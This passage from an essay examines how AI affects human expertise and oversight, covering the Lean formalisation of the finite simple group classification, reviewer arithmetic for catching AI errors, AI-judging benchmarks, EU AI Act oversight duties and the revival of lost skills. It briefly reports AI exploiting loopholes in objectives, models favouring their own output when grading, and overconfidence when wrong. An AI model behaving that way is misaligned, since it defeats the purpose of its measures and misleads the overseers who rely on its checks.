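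The guarantee could fail if the kernel has a bug, although anyone can write a second checker and compare the results. Lean also lets people add assumptions without proving them. In an extreme example, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wanted to state the classification in Lean without proving it, and so allowed an assumption under which any statement counts as proved. This is harmless if everyone knows about it, and Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof.

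It is harder to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, so somebody has to define "simple" and everything on the list. Some mistakes in these definitions would become apparent because they would make the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. For example, if the definition of the Monster mistakenly described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list.

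Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. If a slip in the definition of one family made it include every finite group, the statement would be true but worthless, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. A definition of "simple" that is too strict causes a similar problem, because the theorem then covers fewer groups than it seems to. Lean can't detect either mistake, since the proof is valid in both cases.

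People therefore have to read the definitions, but that takes much less expertise than following the proof. One contributor to Lean Zulip (2024), a forum for Lean users, expected the 26 exceptions to be easy to define because they all have short descriptions. Some of the infinite families need more sophisticated definitions. Even so, a mathematician who knows some group theory and can read Lean should be able to check the definitions without having studied the 15,000 pages, and far more people can do that than could vouch for the original proof.

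The proof also no longer depends on AI. Anyone can download the code and run the checker, even if Axiom closes and its agents disappear. But Lean changes, so people or AI systems will have to keep the 43 million lines working with later versions.

### Knowing the theorem and knowing the proof

*Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, a philosophical study of the classification by Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, distinguishes knowing that a theorem is true from knowing its proof. Someone who knows a proof understands its shape and key steps and can carry out most of them. This knowledge is partly tacit. If Lean finds no errors in Axiom's code, the person running it has good grounds to believe the theorem, but the check does not teach them group theory.

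This changes little for most users of the theorem. Solomon complained in 2015 that most people already treated it as a black box, and now they can do so more safely. But it does affect those who might want to use the proof's methods elsewhere, or find a simpler reason why the list ends where it does. They need to know which ideas the proof depends on, and picking these out from 43 million lines without help would be very hard.

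Axiom's proof might make that easier to learn. The company has published a map of how its parts depend on one another and promises a list of the errors. A student who thinks she has found a shorter argument for one step can test it immediately, whereas in 2015 she might have had to ask one of four busy people. In Henrich's terms, this could reduce transmission loss.

But it could also remove the reason to learn them. One purpose of the second-generation proof was to let later mathematicians check the theorem, and Lean now does that better than any set of books. The other was to make the argument understandable, which won't be fully done until the volumes are finished. A young mathematician could reasonably decide that rewriting a proof nobody doubts is a poor way to start a career. Many had already decided against such work before AI was involved, when the proof was much less secure.

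AI has already removed a motive in this way at least once. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, leads a group in Cambridge that tries to get computers to prove theorems by working out how people do it. Language models can now prove interesting theorems without that understanding. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that one of the main motivations for the group's work has disappeared, though he still considers the work interesting and valuable. If enough people feel that way about finite groups, interest alone may keep the methods alive, much as a minority who always keep learning prevents collapse in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

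### The Fields medallists' statement

Axiom's release came six weeks after a public dispute about what mathematicians are for. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the declaration appeared about a week after AI solved one of the subject's biggest open problems. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

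The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. But they object that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that companies which use famous problems as benchmarks pursue solutions at the expense of understanding. In their account, other mathematicians used to spend a long time discussing and simplifying a solution until it could go into a textbook for students. Supervisors also chose problems partly to develop students' skills. The medallists fear that if AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, "the crucial human transmission chain between mathematicians" will be lost.

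The classification partly supports them, since it shows that a proof can outlive most of the people who understand it. But it is an awkward example for their case against AI, because AI played no part in the weakening of how this expertise was passed on. Human mathematicians produced the proof, announced it before it was complete, and after more than thirty years still had no full version that a newcomer could read.

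In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish. If so, the profession is partly responsible for the shortage of people willing to spend years tidying up an old proof, and universities could change this by giving more credit for such work. He also questions the assumption that AI will become very good at proving theorems but stay limited in other respects. A system that could explain the classification well would considerably weaken the medallists' argument.

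Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, welcomes machine proofs as an addition to mathematicians' tools. Nguyen cites the classification as a case in which people already rely on more than any one of them can absorb, and compares the loss of old skills to the loss of older ways of finding longitude, which nobody mourns now that there is GPS. The comparison works for people who only want to use a theorem, but less well for those who want to develop new mathematics from the ideas in the proof. That objection would weaken if AI could develop the new mathematics for them too, which by late 2026 is no longer far-fetched.

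Gowers disagrees with the medallists about values. He says some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to call either group wrong. But he agrees with the medallists that there is a crisis and that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about age 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He got nowhere near a proof, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that made a later part of his education much easier.

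Students with AI may have fewer such failures. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University quoted in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), says AI is too strong a temptation for students who ought to be struggling with exercises. Kwon adds that a problem may have several solutions, but a student who asks AI tends to get just one and loses the chance to see the problem from other angles. If many students get the same solution, the spread in Henrich's model will also shrink.

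Nobody seems to have published 2026 figures showing whether AI has reduced doctoral admissions, funding or posts in mathematics, so the statement and the replies to it are informed opinion about what could happen. Total admissions would be a poor guide anyway, because they don't show how many students take up finite groups. A better measure would be the number of mathematicians under 50 who can explain a major part of the classification, and prove some of it, without looking it up or asking AI. That number was already small in 2015.

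## Checking AI work and correcting its errors with fewer experts

A program can check a formal proof because every step is explicit, but it can't check a cancer diagnosis or a research plan that way. Correcting AI's errors in those still takes people who can do the work, or another AI that makes different mistakes.

### From noticing an error to repairing it

Suppose a group of hospitals buys new scanners, and its AI system starts to miss one kind of breast cancer because the images look slightly different. Somebody has to notice the error, find its cause, convince the people in charge and repair the damage.

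Noticing that an AI system has missed a tumour takes a radiologist who can see it in an image the system has cleared. Lovett's *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026), a different article from Kallel and El Louadi's, distinguishes two kinds of checking. Surface checking catches nonsense, contradictions and wrong formats, and people can learn it by using AI a lot. Substantive checking catches answers that look right but aren't, and it takes knowledge of the subject. Surface checking would not catch the missed tumour, because a report that wrongly clears a patient looks just like one that rightly does.

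AI can also give less warning of its errors than a person would. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that a human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or give a poor reason, while AI systems often show no such signs. Newer models can show some of their reasoning and express doubt, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reports that models still tend to be overconfident when they are wrong.

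Finding the cause of an error takes wider knowledge than noticing it. A missed tumour could be a single unlucky case, or the fault could lie in the scanner, the software or the way a technician positioned the patient. People learn to tell these causes apart by seeing things go wrong. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had used AI encountered fewer errors, and they fell furthest behind programmers who hadn't at finding bugs.

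The radiologist then has to convince others. Lovett describes an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which about 81% of participants noticed errors in an AI's recommendations, yet participants kept following the bad advice. Lovett suggests they couldn't say what was wrong, or treated the system as an authority. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in experience or status can stop a junior from speaking up. If an AI has a better record than anyone in the department, even a senior radiologist may feel like the junior. The hospital's managers also need someone who can tell whether the radiologist is right, and colleagues who can't read a scan unaided will probably ask the same AI.

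Correcting the errors takes the most people. If the hospitals have screened 50,000 women since the scanners arrived, radiologists have to read those images again. Ten radiologists who each read 10,000 mammograms a year could do it in six months if they did nothing else. Three would need 20 months, and some of the missed cancers would grow during that time.

An error survives if any one of these stages fails. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, people correct about 66% of errors, but at 70% they correct only about 24%. Deskilling probably harms noticing most, since a radiologist who has stopped looking carefully may still recognise a tumour once a colleague points to it. A radiologist who never learned to read scans unaided may not see it even then, so never-skilling also makes people harder to convince.

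### How many reviewers it takes

A group of reviewers can miss far fewer errors than any one of them. If five reviewers each catch half of all errors and check the same work independently, all five will miss an error only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

The gain from having five reviewers disappears if they all rely on the same AI and miss whatever it misses. They then miss the same half of the errors, so four of them add nothing. In the table, each reviewer alone catches half of the errors, but all of them miss certain errors because they share an AI.

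| Reviewers | Errors missed if independent | If 10% are hidden from everyone | If 25% are hidden | If 50% are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 28% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 12% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

If a quarter of the errors are hidden, ten reviewers do no better than two independent ones. A hospital would gain very little by replacing its lost experts with more people using the same software.

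Reviewers' skill and their number can make up for each other, up to a point. Five independent reviewers who each catch 50% of errors together miss about 3%. If deskilling cuts each reviewer's catch rate to 30%, the five miss 17%, and it takes ten to get back to about 3%. If only two reviewers remain at that lower rate, they miss 49%. Adding reviewers also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 5% of sound work, five will together object to about 23% of it, and somebody has to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

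Reviewers can catch an AI's errors even if they are less accurate than the AI. Lange discusses an opposing argument, that if a system is right more often than you are, you should adopt its answer, because mixing in your own judgment only lowers your accuracy. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 23% of cases, and the AI is right in more than four-fifths of those, so a doctor who always overruled it would add more errors than they fixed. But those disagreements also include four-fifths of the AI's errors, so carefully rechecking just those cases could correct most of its mistakes. A doctor who simply adopts the AI's answer would correct none of them.

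Lange therefore recommends treating the AI's answer as one strong reason among others. People would normally defer to it, but not when the question is outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, when the AI keeps making the same kind of error, when a comparable authority disagrees, or when they know something the AI probably hasn't considered. All of these exceptions are hard to apply unless somebody can form an opinion independently of the AI.

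Checking AI work also takes time. Lovett cites a survey in which 40% of full-time employees had received seriously flawed AI-generated work in the past month, and had spent nearly two hours on average dealing with each instance. At that rate, one person can handle about four a day. In another survey, 60% of employees said they felt confident enough in AI's output that they didn't routinely check it. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes, and note that the answer depends on the field and the stakes. So a profession could need more experts to check AI's work as AI does more of it, even as fewer people learn to do that work.

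AI reviewers could make up for much of the shortage of human reviewers. An AI reviewer that caught 90% of errors would miss fewer errors than three of the human reviewers in this example combined, and working with two of them it would miss 2.5%. This again assumes that the AI reviewer's mistakes are independent of those made by the human reviewers and by the AI that did the work.

### When a mistake becomes the standard

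People usually check work against a reference such as a textbook, a guideline or an answer key. If the reference contains a mistake, a correct answer looks wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found this in question sets used to test AI. Physicists examined 152 apparent failures by an OpenAI model in three sets drawn from public exercises and exams. The model was at fault in only four. In the rest, the question, the answer key or the grading was to blame. One grading program gave no marks for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

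Experts make such mistakes too. In a set of 50 condensed matter physics questions written by specialists, Ansari and colleagues had to repair 29 and discard one. The AI's disagreements with the answer key helped show where to look, but physicists in the right subfield had to decide which was correct. The team examined only 56 of another 70 advanced questions because it lacked the people and expertise to do them all.

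In four of the six sets, the physicists looked only at questions that the model had apparently got wrong on every attempt, so they would have missed any mistake that the model and the answer key shared. A developer who trained a new model on that key would pass the mistake on to the model, and a lecturer who used the key to mark students' work would pass it on to the students. People can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it, as participants in Vicente and Matute's experiment did when they repeated the AI's biases in their own judgments.

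A mistake can therefore outlast everyone who would have recognised it. Suppose a wrong rule gets into a training manual and everyone who trains afterwards learns it. The people who trained earlier would recognise the error, but they have an average of 15 years left before they retire, and each has a 1% chance per year of spotting the rule and getting it changed.

| People who know the correct rule | Chance that the mistake outlasts them all |
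|---|---|
| 30 | 1% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 3 | 64% |

Someone may still work out later from bad results that the rule is wrong, but they will have to argue against the manual and against colleagues who all learned from it. Walter's error remained in the classification of finite simple groups for about forty years, and two of the original specialists were still available to help when it was discovered.

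### Checking work that has a right answer

For some kinds of work, AI may already be a better checker than most experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. The results suggest that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations, even in specialised topics. An agent that can do a calculation can also check someone else's answer by redoing it.

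Chandra and colleagues don't think any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these problems. A human panel would need specialists from a dozen fields to check what one AI agent can in an afternoon. Using fewer human checkers for this kind of work could well reduce mistakes.

But Chandra and colleagues call these problems "turn-the-crank" research, which applies a known technique to a new case. Physicists must first build a theory, decide which question to ask of it and turn that question into a calculation. An AI can find an error in the calculation and still miss that the question was a poor one. Chandra and colleagues therefore think research still needs human experts, though they acknowledge that this could change soon.

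### Checking work that experts can only judge

It is harder to test whether AI can judge a plan before anyone has carried it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. The test consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers agreed about 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the other models did no better than chance.

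Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the results are too imprecise to rank the models. They do suggest that a model can be good at other hard tasks and still lack this kind of judgment.

Some pairs contained two proposals that answered the same question. Fable 5's 69% accuracy on the other pairs implies that it was right on only about a quarter of these same-question pairs. According to Baig and colleagues, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question as asked, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on same-question pairs rose by 17 points. A checker with this habit could approve work that follows its instructions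 closely but doesn't serve their purpose.

The experts' judgments are an unreliable standard too. Before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion raised agreement from 59% to 68% among confident judgments, but did not raise it across all judgments. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objects that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with experts, so a model that identified something they had all missed would lose marks for it.

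AI does better when experiments can answer the question. In Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), models and 24 human experts designed a series of experiments on set problems in AI research, and a separate AI carried out the models' experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score, although the margin of error ranges from almost no advantage to a more than fourfold one. AI probably did better here than in TASTE because the models could see the result of each experiment before designing the next.

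Choosing a research question may be harder for AI than designing a study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI's work with published studies by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

AI checkers may also be biased towards AI's work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people. The leading models scored 65% on average in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If this bias is general, having one copy of a model check another's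 work would be much less useful to a company than getting an independent second opinion.

These weaknesses may not last. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap on their test, and Sherburn finds that the best models' advantage in computing has recently doubled about every three months. But to know whether an AI has become a good judge of research plans, people need experts whose judgment they trust, or years to see how the plans turn out. Anthropic cites a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that AIs doing research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people misjudge the work and miss its errors.

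### Whether overseers need the skill themselves

The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that people could lose their skills even if AI makes few errors. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that civilisation has lasted only because each generation has learned from the one before, which he estimates has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning. Once machines can run civilisation, people have much less reason to keep teaching and learning. Russell calls the resulting loss of ability enfeeblement. He thinks the remedy is mainly cultural, because no technical fix can make people want to be capable.

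In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) focus more on power than on skill. They argue that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI seizes control. A profession could keep all its skills and still have this problem. For example, a radiologist might see exactly what is wrong with a system but be unable to make anyone listen.

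Lovett's argument is the closest to the one about critical populations. It treats a profession's experts as a shared resource, like a pasture that many farmers use. As with software engineers, the shortage would come years after companies stopped hiring juniors. If they stopped in 2023, Lovett estimates that experienced people would become scarce sometime between 2030 and 2045, and that older experts would keep catching AI's errors until then.

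Lovett predicts the shortage only in fields where AI still needs human checking. The prediction also depends on the claim that people who use AI become less able to work without it. Lovett treats this claim as established, but the Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies make it less certain for experienced doctors.

Others think overseers mostly need to know what they want and whether they are getting it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. People already oversee experts this way. A homeowner who can't fix a roof can tell that it leaks, and a hospital board whose members can't perform surgery can check whether fewer patients are dying. If oversight requires only this, society could still correct AI's errors even if a profession lost most of its practitioners.

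Checking AI work with fewer experts works well when the results are quick and easy to see. For example, anyone can compare yesterday's weather forecast with today's weather without understanding the model that produced the forecast.

Breast screening is much less suited to it. In the Swedish trial, the AI group had about 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose a software update raised this rate by a fifth, to 1.86. A health service would need to compare about 280,000 women screened before the update with 280,000 screened after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year would need more than five years to screen that many after the update, and then two more for the last cancers to appear. The company would have updated the software again long before that. A radiologist who reviewed the images of the first few dozen patients could see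 much sooner whether the AI had missed something visible.

In other cases, people hope never to see the outcome. The United States hasn't tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its weapons designers have to judge whether to trust their computer models. Research on the risks of future AI systems has a similar problem, because the failure that reveals a mistake might be the disaster the research was meant to prevent. A security flaw in a program may have no effect until an attacker finds it.

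Even outcomes that arrive quickly can mislead people. Tomašev and colleagues describe how an AI can exploit a loophole in its objective, scoring well on what people measure while defeating the purpose of the measure. A screening system could raise its detection rate by flagging many tiny growths that would never have caused harm. Someone has to know which growths are dangerous to recognize that the higher rate is not a real improvement.

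Overseers who can judge only goals and outcomes may be enough for much ordinary work, but not where errors stay hidden for years. Even then, not every overseer has to be a practitioner. A hospital board could rely on a small independent team that regularly rereads a random sample of scans without AI, and the board would then only need to understand the team's report.

### What EU law asks of overseers

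The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Most AI that writes software or proves theorems falls outside this group. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

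- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system safely.

Several of these abilities call for substantive checking in Lovett's sense, because people can't reliably notice a plausible wrong answer without knowing the subject. Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. Providers could help by having the system explain its answers, but *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews evidence that detailed explanations can overwhelm busy users and make them more likely to accept the AI's answer.

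Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. If each reviewer catches half of the false matches, a quarter would still get through, or more if the system's confident answer sways them both.

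These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and a year later to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under that agreement, Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone in late 2026.

Once the duties apply, Article 26 will also require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer could comply by hiring someone who learned the work before AI took it over. Neither article requires anyone to train that person's successor or to give overseers regular practice doing the task without AI.

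## Rebuilding a lost skill and keeping enough people to do it

An organisation that stops practising a skill because a machine does the work better may later want the skill back. This happened to the US Navy with celestial navigation. The navigator uses a sextant to measure the angles of the sun and stars above the horizon, then calculates the ship's position using an almanac, books of tables and a lot of arithmetic. A skilled navigator can get within about a mile and a half, whereas by 1995 satellites could place a ship to within feet, according to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015). The Naval Academy cut its full course in 1998.

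The Navy ended the rest of the teaching in stages. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Academy's own account, says that the Navy's officer training programmes at civilian universities dropped the subject in 2000 and the Academy dropped what remained in 2006. The fleet ended its training the same year. The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in the summer of 2015, mainly because it feared cyberattacks on GPS. Arneson also gives other reasons for wanting a backup, such as electrical faults and broken satellites.

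### Who could still teach it

The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared materials with the Naval Academy. Some people in the fleet had kept the skill too. On USS Bonhomme Richard, a sailor named Fox taught it to the ship's enlisted navigators, called quartermasters, who had never had a course in it (Naval Today, *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*).

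At first the Naval Academy restored very little. Students got three hours of theory and didn't learn to use a sextant, according to Ocean Navigator, while the Navy's surface warfare school gave officers 26 hours of classes and sextant practice. One student thought learning to use a sextant could take a year, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*.

In 2016, four visiting Merchant Marine students helped the quartermasters of a Navy destroyer navigate from Japan to Guam. Justin Harts, who set the challenge aboard his ship, admits in *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants* that he was too rusty to teach celestial navigation himself. Using a watch, a pocket calculator, sextants and books, the students and quartermasters covered 1,341 miles, strayed at most four miles from their course, and sighted the island.

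By 2026 the Navy's main course for ship navigators lasted seven weeks, two more than the year before, though only part of it covers celestial navigation. The commander of the surface fleet now requires ships to practise celestial navigation whenever they cross an ocean, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. No published test seems to compare today's navigators with their 1990s counterparts, so nobody outside the Navy can say whether today's navigators are as good.

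This was an easy skill to bring back. Most of it was already in textbooks and tables, the Academy still had its sextants, and the Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching it throughout. Still, five years passed between the return of officers' training and the planned start of the new courses for enlisted sailors. A profession would probably need much longer to rebuild a skill that takes ten years to learn and that no school has kept teaching.

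### An outage, a withdrawal and a second opinion

A ship that loses GPS for a day needs one person on board who can use a sextant. If GPS never came back, every ship would need several, and the Navy would need enough instructors to keep training them. Navigators also use the skill while GPS is working. An instructor on the 2026 course says people who learn on paper first can look at a display and think "that doesn't look right".

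Professions that use AI could need people for the same three reasons, and each reason requires a different number of people. Suppose AI reads 1,000 brain scans a day for a region's hospitals, and 100 of them can't wait until the next day. A radiologist working without AI can read 40 scans in a shift.

| What happens | Work for people | Radiologists needed | When they must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
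| The AI fails for a day | 100 urgent scans | About 5, so that one is always on duty | Within the hour |
| The hospitals give up the AI for good | 1,000 scans a day | At least 35 | Before the switch-off, if there is any warning |
| The AI keeps running but may be wrong | A random 20 scans a day | 2 or 3 | All the time |

A short AI outage leaves no time to retrain anyone, so five radiologists who read scans unaided every month are more useful than 50 who last did so ten years ago. If hospitals stop using the AI permanently, the number of people who have learned the skill matters more. With a year's warning, many former practitioners could retrain, and hospitals could postpone some less urgent scans.

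Checking an AI that is still in use takes the fewest people, but they have to form their own opinion before they see its answer. Their jobs are also the easiest to cut, because even good checkers will rarely find a mistake if the AI is sound.

### How fast a profession can grow back

If the hospitals had no warning, or if the whole country had to give up the AI, the remaining practitioners would have to train new ones. Suppose the country needs 50,000 practitioners and each one trains three others every five years. If nobody retires, the number quadruples every five years. A country starting with 200 practitioners would need 20 years, growing to 800, 3,200, 12,800 and then 51,200. If it started with 5,000, it would need 10 years, growing to 20,000 and then 80,000.

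The table shows how many years it takes to pass 50,000, counted in whole five-year rounds, if each practitioner trains more or fewer people.

| Practitioners at the start | One trainee each | Three trainees each | Nine trainees each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

If each member trains three people, a reserve 25 times as large saves only ten years. Better teaching can save as much time as a larger reserve. A reserve of 200 whose members each train nine people would take as long to rebuild the skill as a reserve of 1,000 whose members each train three. Retirement makes fairly little difference, provided the first teachers stay for one round of training. Even if the original 200 all left after five years, there would be 38,400 practitioners after 20 years.

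These numbers leave out two problems. While there are only 200 practitioners, patients need them as much as trainees do, and every hour of teaching takes them away from urgent work. The other problem is that a small group's skill can decline. By Henrich's formula, 200 people can sustain a difficulty (α/β) of only 5.9. If the skill has a difficulty of 7, a reserve of 200 loses almost 0.9 of a standard deviation of skill per generation while it waits, so the profession could survive but lose its hardest techniques. A reserve of 5,000 can sustain a difficulty of 9.1.

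### Crafts that few people pay for

Some skills survive for generations after machines have taken over most of the work. In the UK, the charity Heritage Crafts tracks many of them in its Red List of Endangered Crafts. It rates each craft as extirpated (no longer practised in the UK), critically endangered, endangered or currently viable. The rating depends on the number of craftspeople and trainees, their average age, the chances to learn the craft and the state of the market.

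There is no official critical population, and Bertram (2017) explains in the first edition of *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts* that the number a craft needs varies and is hard to establish. As a rough guide, crafts with fewer than five practitioners are usually critically endangered and those with more than a hundred are usually viable. By Henrich's formula, a hundred people can sustain a difficulty of only 5.2, so these viable crafts may be fairly easy to pass on, or their practitioners may learn a lot from people abroad and in related crafts. Some crafts may also count as viable while their best work gets worse, because the list mainly assesses whether anyone will still practise them.

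The 2025 edition assessed 285 crafts and found 72 critically endangered, 93 endangered and 115 viable, which leaves five extinct, according to Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions*. Salvo's *Endangered crafts* reports that 146 of the 259 crafts on the 2023 list were at risk, so the share at risk has risen only from 56% to 58%.

A single craft can decline much faster. Glove making was listed as viable in the 2017 edition and as critically endangered in 2025, and organ building went from viable to endangered. Some of these changes may reflect better information, but they suggest that a profession could miss most of a decline if it counted its practitioners only once a decade.

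The five lost crafts produced hand-stitched cricket balls, lacrosse sticks, beaten gold leaf, mouth-blown flat glass, and moulds for handmade paper. The last maker of paper moulds died in 2017, according to the Heritage Crafts Association's *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2019). IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025) reports that no craft has been added to the five since 2023. However, two years is a short time for a craft to disappear.

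People have also brought crafts back. Sieve making was listed as extinct in 2017, but two new makers had revived it by 2019, according to PITA's *371 craft skills under threat including hand papermaking and mould making*. The last British company to blow flat glass stopped in 2022, Ward writes in *Blowfish Glass*, and the glassblower Elliot Walker is now working to revive the technique with a grant from Heritage Crafts. Walker could already blow other kinds of glass. Like the Inughuit, British glassblowers also have outsiders to learn from, because craftspeople in Germany still make flat glass by mouth, including about 1,300 panes for the clock faces of Big Ben.

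Making a living from these crafts is harder than learning them. Geraint Parfitt, one of two people in Britain who still make clogs entirely by hand, spends up to ten hours on a pair and says customers won't pay for the time, according to the BBC's *Clog making and thatching*. He works at a museum, where he also talks to visitors. Many craftspeople can't afford to stop production long enough to train a successor.

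Amateurs avoid that problem because they don't need the income. Lacemaking survives almost entirely through them, according to a member of the charity writing for EXARC, an experimental archaeology association. But the 2025 Red List moved bobbin lace from viable to endangered, so their enthusiasm may not be enough either. Amateurs are also unlikely to keep surgical skills alive, because nobody can practise surgery as a hobby.

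### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go is a better comparison for AI, because computers now play it better than any human. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) uses a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and they tried more moves that nobody had recorded before. Memorising the AI's moves doesn't fully explain the improvement.

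Competition probably protected the skill. Players can train with AI but must play matches without it, and people still want to watch them play. A professional who let AI do the thinking in training would start to lose. Most hospitals and software companies have no such check, because their staff can use AI for the work itself and customers care mainly about the result.

The study is also weak evidence about never-skilling, since most people who were professionals by 2021 had learned the game before AI could teach it. The newest players learned it afterwards. In December 2025 the Korea Baduk Association had 456 professionals, according to the Korean reporter Han. One of them, Yu Ha-jun, was born three months after Lee's defeat and had just become the country's youngest ever professional at nine. That shows a child who grows up with AI can still turn professional, although Yu qualified by beating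 other children who had also grown up with it.

Go may be losing some of its variety. Professionals now train by copying AI's moves as closely as they can, and their openings have become more alike, according to AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In the same report, Lee complained that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art (quoted in smatovic, 2026, *Article*). If players are converging, they could still be strong but share a weakness none of them can see.

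### Practice on a timetable

To keep a skill alive, people can schedule work by hand even when nobody needs it done that way. At Ise Shrine in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main buildings on a neighbouring plot every 20 years, a custom that dates from the seventh century. They last did so in 2013. They could repair the old buildings instead, but rebuilding gives each generation of carpenters a complete job to learn on.

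The interval between rebuildings determines how many of the builders have done the job before. If carpenters work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, half of them took part in the previous rebuilding when the interval is 20 years. With a 30-year interval, only a quarter would have, and with a 40-year interval, none would have. A carpenter who starts at age 20 can help with one rebuilding and lead part of the next.

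Civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but carpenters were able to resume it, so the timetable can't be the only reason the skill survived. Japanese carpenters presumably kept building other things in wood, which would have helped them start again, just as related skills helped the engineers who remade Fogbank.

The Navy's rule about ocean crossings is a modern timetable of this kind, with a much shorter interval. Emergency skills need a short interval because a surgeon who last did an operation 20 years ago may know how to teach it but shouldn't have to perform it at short notice.

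### AI as a teacher

AI could make all of this easier by teaching. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee, who now demonstrates Go software, says AI could make the game easier to take up. If a good AI tutor let each practitioner train nine people instead of three, a reserve of 5,000 could grow to 50,000 in five years instead of ten. A tutor could also reduce how much of the skill is lost as it passes from teacher to student.

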